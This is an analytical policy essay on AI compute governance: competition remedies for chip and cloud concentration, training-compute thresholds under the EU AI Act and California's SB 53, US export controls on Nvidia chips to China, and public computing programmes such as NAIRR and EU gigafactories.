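In late 2026 the market looks closest to Brent Crude AI. The leading labs have stayed within months of each other, are cutting prices, and are signing compute contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars. This supports Ferguson's focus on chips and infrastructure. If AI research speeds up enough for one lab to pull away, the market would move toward Big AI, and competition among models would need much closer attention.

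Gahntz expects chip and compute providers to do well in all four scenarios, so some policies make sense whichever scenario happens. These include requiring interoperability and making it cheaper to leave a cloud provider.

### What each remedy would change

**Merger control** can stop a company from buying a competitor or a supplier its competitors depend on, but not from becoming dominant by building its own data centres. Lower revenue thresholds for merger review would cover takeovers of companies like Hugging Face, which have little revenue but many users. Authorities could also require companies to report large deals that combine licences with hiring. Both changes would have to be in place before a bust, since an authority can rarely undo a takeover once the companies have combined their staff and chips.

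**Non-discrimination duties** would make a compute supplier treat rivals as it treats its own lab, much as the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required railroads to treat their customers alike. *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) applies a similar idea further along the supply chain, to the treatment of companies that build applications on others' models.

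Equal treatment is hard to define when there aren't enough chips. Suppose a supplier has 100 units, its own lab wants 60, and two rivals want 60 and 40. Dividing the chips in proportion to the requests gives them 37.5, 37.5 and 25. If the first rival doubles its request to 120, it gets about 54.5 and the others get less. The rule would reward over-ordering, which is already a problem. A regulator could use past purchases instead, but that would favour established customers over start-ups.

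**Separation** would remove the conflict of interest. If Google had to sell its cloud and chip business, the new owner would have no lab of its own to favour, though it might still prefer Anthropic to a start-up because Anthropic buys more. DeepMind would lose its assured supply, and Google would lose some of the benefit of designing chips and models together. An authority would need strong evidence of harm to justify those losses, and no public evidence yet shows that Google has deprived a rival of compute.

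**Portability** lets customers move their work between clouds. FTC staff found signs in OpenAI's public code that it was still moving to Azure 17 months after agreeing to do so in 2019. A lab that spends $100 million a month on compute would save $10 million a month by moving to a cloud that is 10% cheaper. It would take 20 months to recover a moving cost of $200 million, but five if common standards cut that cost to $50 million. Portability is useful in all of Gahntz's scenarios, but it helps little when the other clouds are full or the customer still owes its old supplier a minimum payment.

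**Limits on exclusive deals** would keep a supplier from locking up customers, or a customer from locking up supply. American courts have usually found such deals unlawful only when they cover roughly 40% or more of a market, although the threshold can be lower for a monopolist. Nvidia's exclusive position at OpenAI's Ohio campus covers an initial 4.25 GW, less than 5% of the roughly 90 GW of AI data centres that the IEA expects the world to add by 2030. An authority would therefore have to assess all of Nvidia's exclusive deals together. Shortening the deals would be a milder remedy than banning them, since a supplier could still recover its investment and competitors could bid regularly.

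## Compute thresholds, export controls and public computing

Governments also regulate AI compute directly. They impose legal duties on developers whose models took at least a certain amount of computation to train, decide which foreign customers may buy AI chips, and pay for computing power of their own.

### Why governments regulate through chips

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) found compute easier to govern than the data, algorithms and people that also go into AI, because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because a few companies control its supply chain.

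Large concentrations of compute are detectable because they need big buildings and a lot of power. A 90-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOPs would need about 19,500 H100s working at a third of their rated speed, which would draw about 28 megawatts including their share of other equipment. A run of 10²⁵ FLOPs over the same period would need a tenth of that power, which an ordinary data centre could supply without attracting attention. Satellite images also don't show what the chips are doing, so a regulator needs reports from the owner.

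Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can stop others from using it. A published algorithm isn't, since anyone can copy it for free. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method.

A regulator can measure compute by counting chips and looking up their speed, but has no similar way to measure a research team's talent.

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines TSMC uses to print their very fine circuits. A government with influence over either company can affect the supply of chips far beyond its borders.

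Sastry and colleagues also warned that the same properties could help an abusive government. Reports on who uses compute could expose private information about customers, and a regulator's records of training runs would be an obvious target for spies. Hackers or a would-be autocrat could gain control of a remote off switch built into chips. Central control of compute could entrench whoever already has power. They recommended leaving consumer devices and small-scale computing alone, reviewing the controls regularly, and using them only for risks serious enough to justify acting before any harm occurs.

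### What the thresholds require

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both use a compute threshold to pick out the models that need the closest attention.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ FLOPs | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Main duties | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | Publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers |
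| Extra duties for large companies | None | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report on risks from internal use |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 defines a large company as one whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law is concerned with catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage. Its fines are small for the companies it covers. A $1 million fine equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. At the same rate, a fine of 3% of annual revenue under the EU law would be about $2 billion.

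Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, is a useful test case because Meta published the numbers. It has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6ND = 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs

That is almost four times the EU threshold but 38% of California's. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released the same year, is below both. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so N includes only the 37 billion parameters it uses for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the total is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, a third of the EU threshold.

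The formula covers only pretraining, but both laws count later stages too. The total under California's SB 53 includes the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", according to the law firm Orrick's guide, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Llama 3.1 would therefore have crossed California's threshold if Meta had added another 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs of reinforcement learning. The EU law also counts compute used to generate synthetic training data. SB 53's definition doesn't mention synthetic data, so a company could argue that a small model trained on a large model's outputs used very little compute.

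Under SB 53, a start-up that slightly modifies someone else's huge model doesn't become a frontier developer, because the threshold applies to the computing power the developer itself has used or intends to use. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, had a separate threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations for companies that fine-tuned a model the bill already covered, according to a California Assembly analysis. The bill would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

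### Capable models below the threshold

Most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, are below California's threshold. Kaplan's figure of under 10²⁶ FLOPs already includes reinforcement learning, so the models remain below the threshold even under SB 53's broad definition of training compute.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, drew the same conclusion. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports him as saying that a rule based only on 10²⁶ would miss some capable models and had already left an incident involving Hugging Face outside the rules. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. Since the lower threshold would cover more of Anthropic's own models, the recommendation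 is more credible than a proposal aimed at its rivals would be.

SB 53 probably still covers Anthropic as a company. Kaplan said "most" models, so one or more may have exceeded the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and a single such model makes its developer a frontier developer. But the reports and safety frameworks the law requires are about frontier models, so they might not cover a Claude model with similar abilities that was trained with less compute. A company that kept every model below the threshold would have none of the law's duties for frontier developers, however large its revenue, because the revenue test only adds duties for companies that have already passed the compute test.

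Better methods will make this problem worse. If efficiency keeps rising sixfold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOPs to train today will take a tenth of that in about 15 months. Sastry and colleagues expected any given ability to need less compute over time, but the most capable models to need more. On that view, a threshold would miss new models that only match older ones but still cover the most capable. Kaplan's disclosure shows that a threshold can also miss some of the most capable models.

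*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that once pretraining is not the main source of progress, regulators can no longer follow chips and energy to see who is scaling up, or use scaling laws to predict roughly how capable the next model will be. Outsiders now struggle even to estimate the compute behind a model. Ryan Greenblatt guessed that Claude Mythos took about 10²⁷ FLOPs, according to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. That could be right, but McCandlish said outsiders generally overestimate Anthropic's training compute.

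Lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOPs for everyone could bring many start-ups under the rules. An H100 fleet running at a third of its rated speed, at $2.35 an hour per chip, could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOPs for about $99 million and one of 10²⁵ for about $10 million. Many start-ups can raise $10 million, which is a good reason to apply the lower threshold only to large developers, as Anthropic suggests. Even the lower threshold might miss some of the 2026 models, because many used far less than 10²⁶ FLOPs and Anthropic hasn't said how many were also below 10²⁵.

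Another option is to regulate the company. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would apply its full licensing scheme only to companies with very large revenue and AI spending, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*. A company couldn't avoid such a rule by training more efficiently, and the rule could cover experiments and internal AI agents as well as released models. A revenue test alone would miss a well-funded new lab with nothing to sell, so the spending test matters. But a company can spend heavily on AI for purposes such as recommending videos, without building anything dangerous.

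The most sensible rule would probably use company size to decide who must report, and compute and capability tests to decide which models need closer scrutiny. The EU is closer to this than California, because the Commission can designate a model below the 10²⁵ threshold if it is capable enough, and can change the threshold without a new law. In California, a state department must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

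### Who may buy AI chips

Export controls let a government stop a chip maker from supplying a foreign customer, however much the customer would pay. The United States began restricting AI chips for China in October 2022. It tightened the rules a year later because companies such as Nvidia were selling chips designed to fall just below the performance limits, according to the Romanian article *Cum a avut acces China la cipurile Nvidia pentru inteligența artificială*.

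In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The H200 was then about 18 months behind Nvidia's best chips, which remained off-limits, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions for export. Exports couldn't reduce the production capacity available to American customers, and China could get at most half as many chips as those customers. A laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the US government charged a 25% tariff.

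In November 2026 the administration added rules for countries that had become alternative routes. The table shows the position in early December.

| Buyer | What the American rules allow |
|---|---|
| Company in mainland China | H200-class chips with a licence; no newer Nvidia chips |
| Data centre in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or two other newly added countries | Advanced AI chips with a licence |
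| Data centre outside the United States that rents large amounts of compute to Chinese companies | No advanced AI chips |
| American company building in the United States | Any chip, without an export licence |

The last route to China had been a legal one, in which Chinese companies remotely rented chips in data centres in places such as Singapore. Those data centres expanded while policymakers in Washington argued over a worldwide licensing system that the US never enforced.

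Approved chips don't always reach their buyers. The administration approved almost 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. In November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing hadn't let them in. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so that stock was equivalent to about a third of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000. Nvidia has since stopped shipping its licensed H200s to China and hasn't explained why.

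During a shortage, export controls mostly move chips to other buyers. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rules could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue in the following year. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said the rules wouldn't affect total revenue because other customers were already waiting, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia has an interest in reassuring investors, but its long order backlog makes her claim plausible.

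### How much gets through

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. If complete servers cost $40,000 per chip, that sum would buy about 62,500 chips, or roughly a tenth of the computing power that Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought into China through 2025. No court has tested the charges yet, but they show that prosecutors believe smuggling happens on an industrial scale. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had said for years that there was no evidence of this.

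Enforcement is slow because, although a chip is easy to withhold before it is sold, once it reaches a warehouse abroad the American government has to find out who is using it. American authorities spent more than two years investigating whether Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had diverted chips to China, and put it on a trade blacklist only in November 2026. Megaspeed hadn't needed a licence to buy chips for Singapore, and Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company in June 2025.

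### Do the controls slow China?

Supporters of the controls say China's labs are short of chips and would catch up if they had more. Saif Khan, a former White House official, said the January rule would allow about two million chips into China, as much compute as a typical American frontier company owned, according to The News International's *US formally approves Nvidia H200 chip exports to China*. OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, so Khan's comparison is about right. Chinese labs were six to seven months behind American ones in late 2026. It isn't possible to tell how much of that gap comes from the controls, but the Chinese labs would probably have run more experiments with more chips.

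Critics say the controls force China to build an industry that will eventually not need American chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, Chinese companies have worked harder on their own processors since 2022, and Huawei's Ascend 910C has become good enough for some national and commercial uses, although it is slower than Nvidia's best. American officials hoped that selling the H200 would weaken demand for Chinese chips while China still could not buy Nvidia's newest processors.

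Beijing's response has weakened that argument. It kept most H200s out and pressed Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, so it seems determined to build its own industry whether or not Americans will sell. It was also subsidising chip makers long before 2022. The controls have probably strengthened that effort, because Chinese companies that once preferred Nvidia now have a reason to help Huawei improve. But Chinese manufacturers can't easily replace ASML's most advanced machines, which they aren't allowed to buy. The controls therefore seem likely to slow Chinese AI for the next few years but leave Nvidia with a stronger competitor later.

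AI companies' views on export controls follow their interests fairly closely. Huang, whose company lost its Chinese sales, lobbied for the H200 to be allowed. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese labs, supports controls, although it also gives up revenue by refusing to sell to companies based in China. OpenAI has stopped supporting controls, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

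Export controls can also restrict an AI company in its home country. In June 2026 the White House imposed them on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two of the most capable models, forcing Anthropic to shut both down on a Friday evening. The administration said users could get around Fable's safeguards. Mowshowitz's *AI #173*, written on the seventh day of the shutdown, argues that the supposed flaw was just the ability to fix insecure code, which other models also had. Whether or not the models were dangerous, officials acted before negotiating. Sastry and colleagues had this kind of power in mind when they called for procedural safeguards.

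### How large is public computing?

Governments can also buy compute and decide who gets it. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is meant to give academics and small companies the chips, data and software they can't afford. In 2023 its task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years. The pilot that began in January 2024 was much smaller and relied on contributions from government agencies and companies. At $2.35 an hour per chip, the full $2.6 billion would rent about 21,000 H100s continuously for six years.

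CalCompute, California's planned public computing cluster, has no chips yet. SB 53 set up a 14-member group to plan the cluster, which would preferably be at the University of California. The group's report is due by 1 January 2027, and the plan goes ahead only if the legislature funds it. The university could also accept private donations.

The EU's plans are much larger. In July 2026 it launched a scheme for at least seven "gigafactories", or large AI data centres, with up to €10 billion of public money and an expected €20 billion from private investors, according to El Balad's *ماكرون يدعو أوروبا لتوفير الحوسبة والتمويل اللازمين لمنافسة عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). Fakti.bg's *Macron* gives the same total but also mentions an Associated Press figure of $11.4 billion, which probably covers only the public money.

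Nvidia's sales forecast for OpenAI's Ohio campus implies $35 billion to $47 billion of equipment per gigawatt. At that price, €30 billion (about $33 billion) would equip 0.7 to 0.9 gigawatts, leaving nothing for land or buildings.

President Emmanuel Macron of France wants to raise about €50 billion over five years for Mistral, the French AI developer, and give it one gigawatt by the end of 2028, according to ABC Color's *Macron apuesta por la francesa Mistral para competir con EEUU y China* (2026).

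| Programme | Approximate power | Share of OpenAI's 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, as proposed in 2023 | 0.03 GW | 2% |
| CalCompute | None yet | 0% |
| All EU gigafactories | 0.7–0.9 GW | 37–47% |
| Mistral's goal for 2028 | 1 GW | 53% |

The comparison overstates the relative size of the public programmes, since OpenAI's fleet already exists and will be much larger by 2028. France has reserved 25 gigawatts of electricity for data centres but had only 0.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity installed at the end of 2025, according to ABC Color's *Macron afirma que Europa debe movilizar sus recursos* (2026). Spare power is an advantage when grid connections are slow, but France still has to attract the investment and the chips.

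### What can a smaller fleet do?

A public fleet could train a large model. A gigafactory with 0.1 gigawatts could run about 48,000 GB200 chips. At a third of their rated speed, they would complete 10²⁶ FLOPs, more than most of the 2026 Claude models took, in about two weeks. Finding the methods would be harder. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using roughly a gigawatt for R&D alone, more capacity than the entire gigafactory budget would pay for. A public lab could train a good model by copying published methods, but it would struggle to keep up with a company that runs far more experiments.

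Smaller projects would benefit sooner. Twenty-one thousand H100s could supply 175 teams at a time with 120 chips each, the number that one start-up couldn't rent for two months in 2025. If each team needed its chips for two months, about 1,050 teams could use them in a year. Public compute could also support research that companies neglect, such as methods that won't help the next version of Gemini. During a shortage, though, a government that buys chips takes them from other customers, so it changes who gets compute more than it increases the total.

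At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Macron called on countries that don't want to depend on the United States or China to combine their computing capacity and investment, build an advanced open-source model and share it, according to The Brussels Times' *French President slams international inaction on Gaza*. He also wanted every region to be able to audit AI models instead of relying on "a handful of private actors", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Auditing is the more achievable goal because testing a model takes much less compute than developing one, but auditors would still need the owner's permission to examine a closed model properly.

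Building a model together would be harder. Chips scattered across eight countries work less well for this than one large cluster, so the partners would do better to pool their money and build a single site. The host country could then cut off the others' access to it. Sharing the finished model would reduce this risk, since each partner could keep running its own copy, but they would still need the site to train the next one.

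Pooling also wouldn't end Europe's dependence on American chips, and the US government could add conditions to their sale. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) reports that Mistral and ASML plan to develop computing capacity together in Europe, while BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML have committed to chip design centres. ASML gives Europe some bargaining power because American companies need chips made with its machines, but Europe still lacks a chip that can replace Nvidia's.

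Public money doesn't guarantee public control. If governments help Mistral reach one gigawatt of computing capacity without setting conditions, Mistral's managers will decide what runs on it, just as OpenAI's managers do with their chips. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen also wants more private investment in computing, according to Diario Libre's *Ocho gigantes industriales europeos unen fuerzas* (2026), and private investors will expect customers who can pay. A government that wants university researchers or safety teams to have a share would have to write a fixed number of chip-hours into the funding contract, along with a way to check that they received them.
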